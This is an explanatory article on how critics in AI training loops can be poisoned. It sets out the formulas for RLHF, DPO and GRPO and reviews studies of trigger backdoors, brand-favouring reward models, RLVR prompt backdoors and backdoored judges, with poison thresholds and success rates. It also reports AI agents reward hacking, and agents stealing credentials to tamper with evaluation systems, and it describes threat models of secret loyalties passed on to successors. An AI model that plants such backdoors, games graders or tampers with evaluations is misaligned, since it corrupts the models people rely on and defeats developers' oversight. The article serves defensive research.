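# Poisoned critics in AI self-improvement loops

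## How critics steer other models, and what an attacker could change

In AI training, a critic is any model whose scores, rankings or written comments change another model or that model's output. Developers of large language models rely on critics because human grading is slow and expensive, and people find long technical answers hard to check. Any model that learns from a critic may pick up its faults, whether they come from tampering or from a preference that the critic's developers do not know about.

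Poisoning is the deliberate alteration of training data or feedback so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. It may affect the model's behaviour on all inputs, or it may create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Studies usually report an attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attacker's intended behaviour appears. Each study uses its own definition of that behaviour, so rates from different papers may not be comparable.

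### One turn of the loop

In a self-improvement loop, a model repeatedly produces work, a critic evaluates it, and the result is used to update the model, its prompt or its successor. An experiment in *Rubricon* (2026), a paper on generating grading criteria automatically, is typical. It trained Qwen3.5-9B, an openly downloadable model with nine billion parameters, on 1,204 medical prompts from HealthBench, a test set with grading criteria written by experts. Qwen wrote several answers to each prompt, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite checked each answer against a rubric, or list of criteria, to determine its reward. A training algorithm then adjusted Qwen's weights to favor the kinds of answer that had received higher rewards. The training made eight passes over the prompts.

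Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite also graded the trained model on 500 held-out prompts, this time against the experts' criteria. Keeping the grader constant is sensible for comparing rubrics, but it creates a security weakness. A hidden preference in the grader could raise an answer's score during training and again in the test that should catch the problem.

A critic's evaluation can also change something other than the model's weights. In refinement, the model revises one answer in response to a critique, so a bad critique affects only that answer. In automatic prompt improvement, a program rewrites the standing instructions of a deployed system and keeps whichever version the critic scores higher, so an error affects every later user until somebody edits the prompt. The critic's evaluations can also determine which answers go into the next model's training set. This is a form of distillation, which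 means training one model (the student) on text or probabilities that another (the teacher) produced, and a fault passed on this way can outlast the model it started in.

The critic does not have to be a separate system. *What Is Missing* (2026) uses one language model as both writer and critic, with different instructions for each role. The critic writes down what an answer lacks. The study compares a fixed judge, a frozen copy of the starting model, with a moving judge, the current version that training keeps updating. It hypothesizes that the fixed judge may give steadier training even if it is weaker, because a moving judge's standards change whenever the writer changes.

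### What each form of feedback can carry

Feedback comes as a written critique, a score, a label that marks one of two answers as chosen and the other as rejected, or text for the student to imitate. These forms carry very different amounts of information, which can be roughly counted in bits. A chosen-or-rejected label carries at most one bit, a score from 1 to 10 at most 3.3, and a complete ranking of eight answers about 15. Claude Shannon estimated that English prose carries about one bit per letter, so a 200-word critique carries roughly a thousand bits. Training text runs to millions of words, and a student that learns from its teacher's probabilities receives one for every candidate word at every position.

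Some of the richer forms shrink before they reach the model. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the rubric reward as a weighted sum:

r(x, y) = w₁·s(c₁, x, y) + w₂·s(c₂, x, y) + … + wₖ·s(cₖ, x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, each c a criterion, each s the critic's score on that criterion and each w that criterion's weight. The critic may score an answer on twenty criteria, but the training algorithm receives only a single number, the weighted sum of those scores.

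A critique can introduce content, such as a false fact or a particular line of code, that the other model would never have produced alone, whereas a label can only favour an answer that already exists. Critiques are easier to audit, though, because a label such as "answer B is better" gives no reason for the choice. Each label carries little information, but a hundred thousand binary labels can carry up to a hundred thousand bits, which is more than enough to convey a consistent preference.

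### The basic formulas

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers. The developer trains a reward model on these preference pairs to give each answer a score, then trains the language model, now called the policy, to earn high scores. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model replaces the people. It may label the pairs, or act as the judge and score answers directly. Shan and Shao credit Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues introduced in 2022, with pioneering the use of explicit written principles to guide AI feedback.

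The usual loss for training a reward model on a pair, with y⁺ the chosen answer and y⁻ the rejected one, is

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In words: the loss is small when the reward model already scores the chosen answer well above the rejected one, and large when it has them the wrong way round. Suppose it scores the better answer two points higher. A correct label then gives a loss of 0.13, and a reversed label gives 2.13. The reversed label also pulls on the scores about seven times as hard, since the size of the pull is one minus the σ term. False labels therefore have more leverage than their number suggests, and researchers have measured how far a small share of them can bend a reward model.

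With a reward in hand, the developer trains the policy π to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

π₀ is the starting model, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from it. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Without this penalty, the policy may drift into strange text that happens to score well.

The problem has an exact solution, at least on paper:

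π(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

So the ideal trained model is the starting model with its answers reweighted. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, turns this equation around. It solves for the reward in terms of the two models, puts the result into the pairwise loss, and finds that the one awkward term, which depends only on the prompt, cancels:

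loss = −log σ( β·log[π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β·log[π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

The policy now learns directly from preference pairs, without a separate reward model. This saves work, but it also means auditors have no reward model to examine. The critic is whoever labelled the pairs, and the labels are the only record of the critic's judgement.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm in the *Rubricon* experiment, goes back to scores but uses them only in comparison. The policy makes several attempts at one prompt, and each attempt i receives a standardised score, or advantage:

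Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training raises the probability of attempts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) use what they call a standard recipe: groups of eight attempts, one judge whose full score is the reward, and a KL penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

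Because the advantage calculation divides by the standard deviation, a bias too small for anyone to notice in a table of scores can decide the direction of the update, provided that nothing else separates the answers. Suppose a judge scores eight equally good attempts at 7 points each, but adds a hundredth of a point to the two that mention a certain company. Those two get an advantage of +1.73 and the other six get −0.58, the same as if the judge had added three whole points. Large real differences in quality outweigh the bias within a group, but it may still affect training when it points the same way in thousands of groups.

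### Why a weak critic matters to a strong model

A weak critic can steer a strong model because it only has to pick among answers the strong model can already write. Suppose a model gives answer A nine times in ten and answer B once in ten, both competently written, and a critic scores B one point higher. Under the reweighting formula, B's share rises from 10% to 23% with β = 1, and to 99.96% with β = 0.1. The critic's own skill does not enter the calculation.

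Choosing between outputs can be much easier than writing them. A small judge that cannot follow a hard proof will score proofs more or less at random, and random errors tend to cancel over a long training run. But the same judge can recognise a brand name, a flattering tone or a political phrase every time, so it may reliably train a preference into another model even if it is useless for improving that model's mathematics. Experiments in which weak models' critiques improve stronger models also rely on judging being easier than writing, but for a benign purpose.

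Reweighting cannot raise the probability of something the policy never produces. If a behaviour appears in 1% of answers, a group of eight attempts contains it about 7.7% of the time, so one pass through 1,204 prompts would give the critic about 93 chances to reward it. If it appears in one answer in a million, the critic would get about one chance every hundred passes. A critic that only scores is therefore much better suited to strengthening an existing tendency than to planting a new one, and critiques or training text would be more useful to an attacker who wants a specific unlikely output.

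The strong model can also ignore a critique during refinement if it judges the critique to be wrong. It has no such defence against a score used as a reward, because the training algorithm updates its weights whether or not the model would have agreed with the reasons for the score.

### Poisoning and reward hacking

A policy can also learn bad habits from a critic that nobody has tampered with. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes reward hacking as agents completing tasks in unintended ways to get higher or easier rewards. In one example, an agent tasked with recreating a software package found a flaw in the testing interface, copied the original package into its submission and collected a high reward. OpenAI found that this kind of complex cheating became more frequent during a training run that contributed to one of its internal models, and that the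 training then reinforced it.

In such cases the grader has an unintended gap, which the policy finds through its own search. In poisoning, an attacker chooses the gap in advance. The agents in OpenAI's account reasoned at length about how the grader worked, and many kept attacking outside systems days after they had found the correct answer because they had wrongly inferred that the grader also checked the method. A policy under a poisoned critic, by contrast, doesn't need to reason about the grader. It produces ordinary varied answers, some of which happen to match what the attacker wants, and the rewards make those answers more likely.

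Reward hacking typically gets worse the longer and harder a developer optimises against a fixed critic, so a stronger KL penalty or stopping earlier gives some protection. These measures may do little if an attacker has planted a preference for something the model already says occasionally, because the model needs to change only slightly to say it more often. Reward hacking can also be easier to patch, because the developer can read the highest-scoring answers and see the trick. The answers a poisoned critic prefers may look good, and if the critic has a backdoor, the cases that would reveal it may not appear until the attacker chooses.

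Accidental faults can also misdirect a loop, and from inside it they look just like attacks. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a loop that improved the prompt of an agent whose tasks included flagging missing tax clauses. A bug had inverted a label, so a correct flag counted as a false alarm. The improvement program treated the flagging as the defect and deleted the tax-compliance rules from the agent's prompt. The agent's measured score rose while its real work got worse. Every later step would have been the same if an attacker had inverted the label on purpose.

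The paper concludes that optimisation moves toward evaluator errors instead of averaging them out. That is right for systematic errors like this one. Random errors partly cancel when training averages over many answers, but a search that keeps only the best-scoring prompt can still select one that scored well by chance.

### Who could compromise a critic

The parties with some hold over a critic differ a good deal in what they can reach.

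| Party | What it can change | What it usually lacks | What it might want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator, a worker who labels training data | Some of the preference pairs behind a reward model or judge | Sight of the other labels and of the finished critic | Less effort for the same pay, or an advantage for a product or opinion |
| Web publisher | Pages that enter the critic's training data, or that it consults while grading | Certainty that the developer will ever collect the page | Higher scores for answers that favour the publisher |
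| Supplier of weights | The entire critic, before the developer downloads it | Knowledge of the prompts and policies it will grade | One backdoor that reaches many customers |
| Insider, or an intruder with an insider's access | The rubric, the judge's instructions, its weights or its stored scores | Cover, if the company logs every change | A model that secretly serves a person or a state |
| The critic itself, if it has goals its developers did not intend | Every score and comment it gives | Direct control of the other model's weights | Successors that share its goals |

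Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research note that its author calls rough, focuses on the attackers at the bottom of this table: foreign hackers, employees, misaligned AI systems and combinations of them. It describes three hidden behaviours they might train into a model. The first is a secret loyalty that is always active, for instance to advance one person's interests and pass the same loyalty on to other AI systems. The second is a loyalty that stays dormant until the model receives a password. The third is a password that disables the safety training and makes the model obey whatever instructions follow. The author finds the third much less worrying than the loyalties but possibly harder to defend against, and adds that someone with such a password could use it to take control of the models that monitor for attacks.

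Forethought expects these attacks to cause catastrophe only once AI systems match human experts at AI research. This is because, when AI systems do nearly all the work of building their successors, a loyal model can tamper with development so that each later model inherits its loyalty. A model that grades its successors' training would be well placed to do this, though Forethought's note is about poisoned data in general, not critics specifically.

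The easiest attack may involve no poisoned data. In January 2026, a Forethought author suspected that leading AI companies audited their trained models but did not reliably prevent someone from swapping a widely deployed model for another version, and judged that such a swap could be much easier than a sophisticated poisoning attack. A judge inside a training loop is also a deployed model, with weights and written instructions. An insider who replaced it for a week, or added a sentence to its instructions, could distort the rewards without poisoning any training document. Nobody could detect this from a log of the training data unless the log also recorded the scores and which version of the judge gave them.

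A rubric system has even more parts to guard. Shan and Shao divide one into the policy, a general set of principles, a generator that turns the principles into criteria for each prompt, an evaluator that scores the criteria, and a rule that combines the scores. They count readable criteria among the method's advantages. Anyone can read an altered criterion, but a compromised evaluator can misapply a good one.

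Most of these attackers need the critic to keep looking normal. Developers commonly check a judge by measuring how often it agrees with people, but this test is weak against an attack that affects few cases. If a trigger appears in one prompt in a thousand, a judge that gets every one of those cases wrong loses at most a tenth of a percentage point of agreement. Judges that nobody has tampered with are also inconsistent and biased, so an auditor could easily mistake a planted bias for an ordinary one. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language-model judges agree poorly with one another, that their ratings of answers may contradict their rankings, and that they favour text that is long, sounds authoritative or is their own.

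### AI feedback in 2026 and the public record

Training on AI feedback is common practice in 2026. Kim and Choi write that much of post-training, the stage that follows a model's first training on bulk text, now relies on GRPO and language-model judges. *JudgmentBench* (2026) names rubrics and preference comparisons as the two dominant forms of supervision where no automatic check can verify an answer, and describes RLHF and DPO as standard tools. People or models can provide either form of supervision, and *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* notes that developers often use other language models because human supervision does not scale. Of the 19 methods that Shan and Shao tabulate, nine train with GRPO or an extension of it. These researchers' accounts support calling the practice widespread, but they do not show how much of any commercial model's training depends on AI feedback.

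The two reported incidents closest to a poisoned critic in a developer's loop did not involve one. OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded the private reasoning of some models it later released, according to Traders Union's *OpenAI discloses accidental chain of thought grading affecting released AI models*. OpenAI's policy is to avoid penalising misaligned reasoning during reinforcement learning, so that monitors can still read what a model is thinking. This mistake in setting up the reward shows that a grading error can pass through training and reach released products. In July 2026, AI agents stole OpenAI credentials and tampered with the company's cloud environment, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI Agents* (2026). OpenAI said the activity targeted automated systems that evaluate its models' performance but ultimately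 did not affect the records those systems reviewed.

Neither incident is a confirmed case of someone corrupting a critic to change the model that learned from it. Whether this has ever happened is an open question. The lack of reports is weak evidence either way, because a competent attacker would make sure the critic passed its checks, and developers can report only what they have found.

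## Poisoned preference data and the models trained on it

An annotator has the least reach of anyone who could tamper with a critic. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) measured how much damage a dishonest annotator could still do. They found that about 200 false labels were enough to corrupt a reward model, but corrupting the chat model trained against it took about ten times as many. Later studies of poisoned preferences build on their experiment.

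### A trigger word in the preference data

The experiment assumes a common way of collecting safety data. An annotator writes a prompt, reads two answers from a model without safety training, and marks the less harmful one as preferred. The malicious annotator writes harmful requests, ends each with a secret trigger word, and marks the more harmful answer instead. If the attack works, the finished chat model complies with any harmful request that contains the word and refuses the others as usual.

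The attack has to succeed on the reward model first. Write y⁺ for the answer an honest annotator would choose and y⁻ for the one they would reject. For a prompt p, the attacker needs the reward model r to satisfy both

r(p, y⁻) < r(p, y⁺)

r(p + trigger, y⁻) > r(p + trigger, y⁺)

The harmless answer still scores higher on ordinary prompts, but it scores lower when the trigger is present. Tests that don't include the trigger can only check the scores on ordinary prompts, so the backdoor stays hidden.

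To simulate the annotator, Rando and Tramèr took about 42,500 conversations from Anthropic's public harmlessness dataset, appended the trigger to a random share of the prompts and swapped the labels on those pairs. They then trained reward models from the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's LLaMA-2 and tested each on roughly 2,200 other conversations, with and without the trigger. The table gives accuracy, the share of pairs in which the reward model scored the honest choice higher.

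| Poisoned share | Poisoned pairs | 7B, no trigger | 7B, trigger | 13B, no trigger | 13B, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 212 | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | about 425 | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 3% | about 1,280 | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 5% | about 2,130 | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 4,253 | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

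Averaged over the two model sizes, poisoning 0.5% of the pairs cut accuracy under the trigger from 75% to 44%. Below 50%, the reward model scores the harmful answer higher more often than not. If a reward model that matches human preferences 73% of the time had all its preferences reversed, it would still match them 27% of the time, so complete inversion means an accuracy of 27% rather than zero. By that measure, the 7B model had inverted almost completely at 10% poison, and the first 212 pairs had taken it about two-thirds of the way.

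Without the trigger, accuracy always stayed within two points of that of the unpoisoned models, even with 10% of the data poisoned, so an ordinary check of agreement with people would not have detected the poisoning.

At this stage, six other triggers, one of them a single character, worked about as well. Poisoning only the conversations with the widest gap between the harmful and harmless answers did about as well as picking at random. So few poisoned pairs are enough probably partly because the trigger never appears in a clean pair, so no clean pair contradicts the pattern. A language-model judge can also respond to a trigger of this kind.

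### Why the chat model is harder to corrupt

In the second stage, the chat model, now the policy, writes answers to the same prompts, including the poisoned ones, and the reward model scores them. Rando and Tramèr trained the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF at the time. They compared its answers to 224 test prompts with and without the trigger, using a clean reward model to measure harm. The backdoor emerged at a poisoning rate of 5% in both the 7B and 13B models and grew stronger at 10%.

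An attacker who poisons preference data has much less control than one who poisons ordinary fine-tuning data, who can write the harmful answer for the model to imitate. In reinforcement learning the policy writes the answers, and it has to produce a harmful one after the trigger before the reward model can reward it. If the policy complies with 1% of triggered requests and answers each prompt once, one pass through data with 212 poisoned prompts would give the reward model about two harmful answers to reward. With 2,130 poisoned prompts it would get about 21.

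The same reward model still penalises harmful answers on all the clean prompts, and the KL penalty keeps the policy near its starting point. Rando and Tramèr point out that extra poison helps the attacker because it makes the reward model more confident in its inverted scores and gives the policy more triggered prompts on which to find the rewarded behaviour. They also suggest that RLHF tolerates some bad labels because honest annotators often disagree, so the method already has to handle noise.

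Once the backdoor reached the policy, the policy complied with triggered requests even on topics that the poisoned data had not covered. Models that had only imitated the poisoned data did not generalise in this way. An attacker with a narrower aim could succeed with less poisoned data. Poisoning only conversations about murder worked at a rate of 3%, though the backdoor then carried over poorly to other harmful topics.

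Some features of the setup favoured the attacker. The developer reused the annotators' prompts in the PPO stage and ran no quality checks on the labels. Before PPO, the chat model was also trained to imitate the preferred answers in the poisoned dataset, including harmful answers after the trigger. Rando and Tramèr say they included this training step for simplicity and that the attack works without it.

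Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, give reason to doubt that. Their study is the closest thing to a replication, using the same Anthropic data but newer models (Llama-3 8B, and Qwen3 with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters). They used a separate dataset for supervised fine-tuning, the earlier step in which a model imitates example answers, so that they could poison each stage separately. Poisoning 5% of the reward model's pairs while keeping the fine-tuning data clean produced almost no harmful answers after PPO. Poisoning only the fine-tuning data also failed, because PPO with a clean reward model suppressed the backdoor. When they poisoned both with the same trigger, the attack worked on every model except the smallest.

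On this evidence, 5% may be the threshold for an attacker who can poison both stages, and a poisoned critic alone may need more. The comparison is imperfect, however, because Sanderson and colleagues counted harmful answers by hand, while Rando and Tramèr measured shifts in reward, which can reveal smaller changes. It is also unclear which model the newer paper used for its result with only the reward model poisoned. A caption names Qwen3 1.7B, but according to the text, this model resisted even the combined attack.

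### Favourable mentions of a brand

An attacker may want something less conspicuous than a model that obeys a secret trigger. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model mention a chosen entity more often, in a favourable or unfavourable light, without any trigger. They tested six entities, including Coca-Cola, Pfizer and refugees, with both sentiments and two public preference datasets, for a total of 24 cases.

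Their attacker adds new pairs instead of flipping the labels on old ones, and can therefore write the answers. They added 3,500 pairs to the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which is built from Reddit votes, and 2,000 to Anthropic's helpfulness data. These additions equalled 1% and 4.6% of the original pairs. The poisoned answers closely resembled the original good ones, except that they mentioned the entity. Reward models trained on the poisoned data favoured such answers over the original preferred ones between 80% and 95% of the time, depending on dataset and sentiment. Their accuracy on clean pairs did not drop.

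The second stage used Best-of-N, a simpler algorithm than PPO. The policy, the 11-billion-parameter FLAN-T5 XXL, generated 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the best, and the policy was then trained on the chosen answers. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the share of prompts that drew the targeted kind of mention trended upward and reached at least 10%. After three rounds, the attack had succeeded in 18 of the 24 cases. When the target was favourable mention, at least 95% of the top-ranked answers praised the entity for all six entities on the Anthropic data and four of six on the Reddit data. Unfavourable mention was harder to train in, and in five cases it stayed at or below 3%.

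Baumgärtner and colleagues used the failed attacks to estimate what each stage has to contribute. Every attack succeeded when the fine-tuned model already mentioned the entity with the intended sentiment in more than 5.3% of its answers. In all but one of the successful attacks, the reward model scored the poisoned answer higher than the original at least 82.8% of the time. The 5.3% figure makes sense because the model had 32 attempts at each prompt. If mentions at that rate were spread evenly over prompts, about 83% of prompts would yield at least one for the reward model to pick, compared with only 28% at a rate of 1%.

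These thresholds come from one policy and one algorithm, so the exact values may not apply to others. They fit the findings of Sanderson and colleagues that the critic can only select behaviour that something else supplies. In *Best-of-Venom*, that behaviour came from poisoned fine-tuning data, which contained the attacker's answers at a rate of 2.3% or 5.1%.

When the researchers used a clean reward model to rank the poisoned policy's answers, the top answer rarely mentioned the entity unless most of the answers did. As a defence, they therefore recommend getting the reward model's data from a trusted source, or at least from a different source than the fine-tuning data. An attack this strong might also be discovered, since users would notice a chatbot that praised Coca-Cola in nearly every answer.

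### Training without a reward model

In DPO, the preference pair contains the harmful answer, and the loss directly changes the probability that the policy gives it. The policy does not have to find the rewarded behaviour in a separate stage. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (*Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, AAAI 2025) repeated the trigger attack on the same Anthropic data with three 7B models: Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma. They report that the attack worked with 0.5% of the data poisoned, compared with the 4% or 5% needed under PPO.

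That comparison changes both the training method and how the poisoned pairs were chosen, because the 0.5% was not a random sample. The attacker first trained a clean copy of the model and used it to find the pairs with the most influence on training. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of answers to triggered prompts from 1 to 5. With Llama 2, after five passes through the data, poisoning 0.5% of the pairs, chosen for their influence, gave an average rating of 3.42. Poisoning a random 0.5% gave 2.26, no higher than at 0.1%, and it took a random 4% to reach 3.43. So against an attacker who picks pairs at random, DPO was about as robust as PPO in this experiment.

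Rando and Tramèr had found that attackers gained little by choosing pairs for the gap between their answers. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO's two levels of learning weaken efficient attacks based on choosing pairs, and that DPO exposes the policy to them by removing one level. But choosing pairs carefully requires access that an ordinary annotator doesn't have, including the full dataset and a copy of the model. The chosen pairs also transfer poorly between models. The most influential pairs for Llama 2 were almost entirely different from those for Mistral and Gemma, which shared only 22% of their top 0.5% with each other.

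Poisoning was also much easier with a trigger. Without one, an attacker who wanted a generally harmful model had to flip about 25% of the labels, carefully chosen, to match the effect of flipping 50% at random. The researchers call this impractical. In the trigger attacks, both a lower β (a weaker KL penalty) and more passes through the data made the model easier to poison.

Later results differ widely on how much poisoned data DPO can withstand. Sanderson and colleagues poisoned random preference pairs used to train Qwen3 1.7B. The model gave harmful answers to 92.8% of triggered requests when 1.5% of the pairs were poisoned, and to all of them at 2%. Poisoning 0.5% of the fine-tuning data and 1% of the DPO data was more effective than poisoning 1.5% of the DPO data alone, and also had a 100% success rate. The researchers count both as a total of 1.5%, but the 0.5% is a share of 4,500 refusal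 examples, or only about 22 documents. Those documents would not have worked without the poisoned DPO data, since clean DPO returned the success rate to zero even when 4% of the refusal examples were poisoned.

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) found a much weaker effect with far more poison. The trigger was the topic of artificial intelligence, and the target behaviour was an unrequested negative opinion about it. With 10% of the DPO pairs poisoned, the behaviour rose from 1% to 30% of answers in Pythia-2.8B, but only from 1% to 7% in Qwen2.5-7B. The paper suggests the effect was weak because DPO optimises the preference between two answers, not the likelihood of the chosen one. The loss can fall when the rejected answer becomes less likely, even if the chosen answer remains rare.

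A topic is also a vaguer trigger than a fixed phrase, and this model was trained for one pass over the data, while Pathmanathan's were trained for up to five. Nobody has separated these causes. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), a theoretical analysis of flipped labels in DPO, observes that preference labels affect the trained policy less directly and less predictably than numerical rewards do. The spread of results supports this, since the poison share alone does not reliably predict how a DPO-trained model will behave.

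### Replacing the critic with an automatic checker

A developer worried about a poisoned critic might prefer a reward that does not have to be learned. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a fixed program that compares a mathematical answer with the known solution or runs code against tests. Sanderson and colleagues call GRPO with such a checker essentially robust to preference poisoning, because no outside preference labels enter the training. This is true of labels, but it does not apply when GRPO takes its scores from a language-model judge, as it now often does. Even with a checker, the training prompts could still be poisoned.

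Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, planted a backdoor using only prompts, without altering the checker. They added 200 poisoned prompts to training sets of 8,000 to 13,000 problems in mathematics, science and coding, about 2% on average. Each poisoned prompt combined an ordinary checkable problem with a harmful request, and was designed so that refusing the request also meant not giving the solution. Refusals therefore failed the check. Correct solutions that came with harmful text passed, because the checker could not detect that text.

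On the mathematics task, the success rate on triggered harmful requests was 67.1% for Qwen2.5-7B and 75.7% for Llama3-8B after training on poisoned data, compared with 15.6% and 10.7% after training on clean data. The researchers counted a request as a success if any of eight attempts gave a harmful answer, so the rate for a single attempt would be lower. Both poisoned models did about as well as the clean versions at mathematics and on ordinary safety tests.

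The trigger here is a long set of instructions that has some effect even on a model that hasn't been poisoned. On HarmBench, a standard test of harmful requests, it raised the attack success rate on the original Qwen2.5-7B from 23% to 31%. After the poisoned training, the rate with the trigger was 64.5%, so most of the effect came from the training.

This attack needed 200 poisoned prompts, far fewer than the roughly 2,130 poisoned examples in Rando and Tramèr's successful PPO runs. One reason is that the wording of the prompt helps draw out the harmful answer, so the policy does not have to find it by chance. Training also used eight attempts per prompt and five passes through the data, which gave 8,000 chances to find and reinforce the behaviour. Before training, Guo and colleagues tested candidate prompts on other models and kept those that sometimes produced an answer both harmful and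 correct. When they skipped this check, the success rate on another test, StrongREJECT, fell from 72% to 26%.

They also ran Rando and Tramèr's method, with 5% poison in the reward model's data. It gave a weaker backdoor than the other two training methods they tried, RLVR and plain fine-tuning. The comparison used only the poisoned data at the policy stage, which makes it cleaner but less realistic. It still supports the original finding that a backdoor transfers inefficiently from a poisoned reward model to the policy.

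A checker uses no preference labels that an attacker could poison, and it doesn't judge brands or politics, so an attacker can't bias those judgements. But it also removes a safeguard, because a mathematics checker doesn't penalise harmful text on ordinary prompts as a reward model trained on harmlessness data does. This matters when a model already has a backdoor. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) describes a model that acquired a backdoor through poisoned fine-tuning and was then trained with GRPO on 200 clean retail tasks, with a reward only for completing the task. The paper concludes that such a reward does not penalise the hidden behaviour as long as the model can misbehave and still complete the task.

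Watching the training run would probably not help, since Guo and colleagues saw no unusual movement in the overall reward or the variety of the model's answers. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) argues more generally that when a checker sometimes accepts wrong answers, even a complete record of prompts, answers, verdicts and gradients cannot show which accepted answers were correct, because the record's only evidence of correctness is the checker's own verdicts. In the poisoned case, the verdict on the mathematics is right, so a developer would need a separate test of the rest of the text.

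Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their long trigger is easier to detect than a single word. They also say the method is currently impractical for tasks such as sentiment classification, and that they have applied it only to backdoors that unlock harmful answers in general. A poisoned reward model remains more flexible for an attacker who wants to instill a subtle preference in a model.

### How far the old thresholds apply

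The 5% figure from 2023 may be misleading for the much larger datasets of 2026, because it is unclear whether the backdoor depends on the share of poisoned examples or their number. Rando and Tramèr favoured the share. In their experiments, two passes at 3% poison exposed the policy to about 2,550 triggered prompts, more than one pass at 5%, yet produced a weaker backdoor. But the reward model was also less thoroughly inverted at 3%, with 38% accuracy under the trigger compared with 28% at 5%, and that could explain the weaker backdoor by itself.

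Evidence from other kinds of training suggests that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the dataset. Guo and colleagues found that 200 poisoned prompts worked about equally well whatever the size of the clean dataset. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports the same for pretraining, the first stage of training on bulk text. Nearly identical numbers of poisoned documents succeeded in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. If preference data behave the same way, the 2,130 pairs that made up 5% of the dataset in 2023 would still work in a dataset of a million pairs, where they would make up about 0.2%. Neither Rando and Tramèr nor Sanderson and colleagues tested this by changing the size of the preference dataset while holding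 the number of poisoned pairs fixed.

Poisoning may have no sharp threshold. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested 22 models on poisoned preference data and found a log-linear relationship between the share of poisoned data and the size of the effect. A small share would then have a small effect, which might matter if training continued for long enough. The effect could also spread to triggers not in the poisoned data.

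Larger models are not reliably safer. Rando and Tramèr saw no difference between 7B and 13B models, and Fu and colleagues found that the effect of size varied between model families. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) found larger models more susceptible to poisoned fine-tuning on average, with Google's Gemma-2 family as a likely exception. In Sanderson and colleagues' experiments, only the smallest model resisted poisoned fine-tuning combined with a poisoned reward model. *Malice in Agentland* reports an attack success rate above 99% for fine-tuned 14B and 32B models with just 200 poisoned samples. But none of the reward-model experiments described here used a chat model larger than 13B, and these researchers could not test the leading models of 2026.

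Today's models also go through more stages of training, and where the poison enters affects whether a backdoor survives them. In a three-stage test with Llama-3 8B, Sanderson and colleagues found that a clean round of DPO largely removed a backdoor planted during fine-tuning, and a poisoned reward model could not revive it afterwards. A backdoor planted during DPO persisted into PPO when the reward model was also poisoned. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) found that a backdoor planted during pretraining, with 0.1% poison, could survive clean fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO in models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Clean later stages can therefore remove some backdoors, but developers can't count on them to remove every one.

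All the preference thresholds apply to an attacker who controls a small share of the labels. A dishonest annotator fits that description, but in RLAIF a single judge may label every pair. If someone has compromised that judge, it can mislabel every pair whose prompt contains the trigger, so the share of poisoned labels depends on how common the trigger is in the developer's own prompts.

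## A judge with a hidden trigger

Developers often make a judge by fine-tuning a language model on examples of graded answers. Anyone who tampers with those examples can teach the judge to give a top score whenever an answer contains a trigger. *BadJudge* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how well this works at different levels of access to the training data. An attacker with complete control raised the average score of their own model from 1.5 to 4.9 out of 5, although its answers were still poor. An attacker who could only publish text on the web gained about one point, and only with the most conspicuous kind of trigger.

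### Two models that share a trigger

The judge was Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model that the researchers fine-tuned on 100,000 examples from a public dataset of marked answers. Each example contains an instruction, an answer, a reference answer and a rubric, followed by written feedback and a mark from 1 to 5. In the poisoned examples, the answer contains the trigger and the mark is 5.

The attack also needs a model that produces the trigger. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on chat data with the trigger added to every answer, until the model always included it. This candidate model then answered the 80 open-ended questions in MT-Bench, a standard test, and the judge scored the answers. The attack success rate is the share of answers that got a 5, so each answer accounts for 1.25 percentage points.

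Tong and colleagues tried three kinds of trigger: a meaningless rare word, a writing style and a sentence structure. The rare word is easy to spot, while the other two can pass for normal prose.

### What the attacker may choose

A web publisher can include the trigger in a text but cannot control whether the developer collects the text or what mark it receives. The publisher's best option is to include the trigger in very good answers that deserve high marks. To simulate this, the researchers added the trigger only to examples already marked 5, so every mark remained correct.

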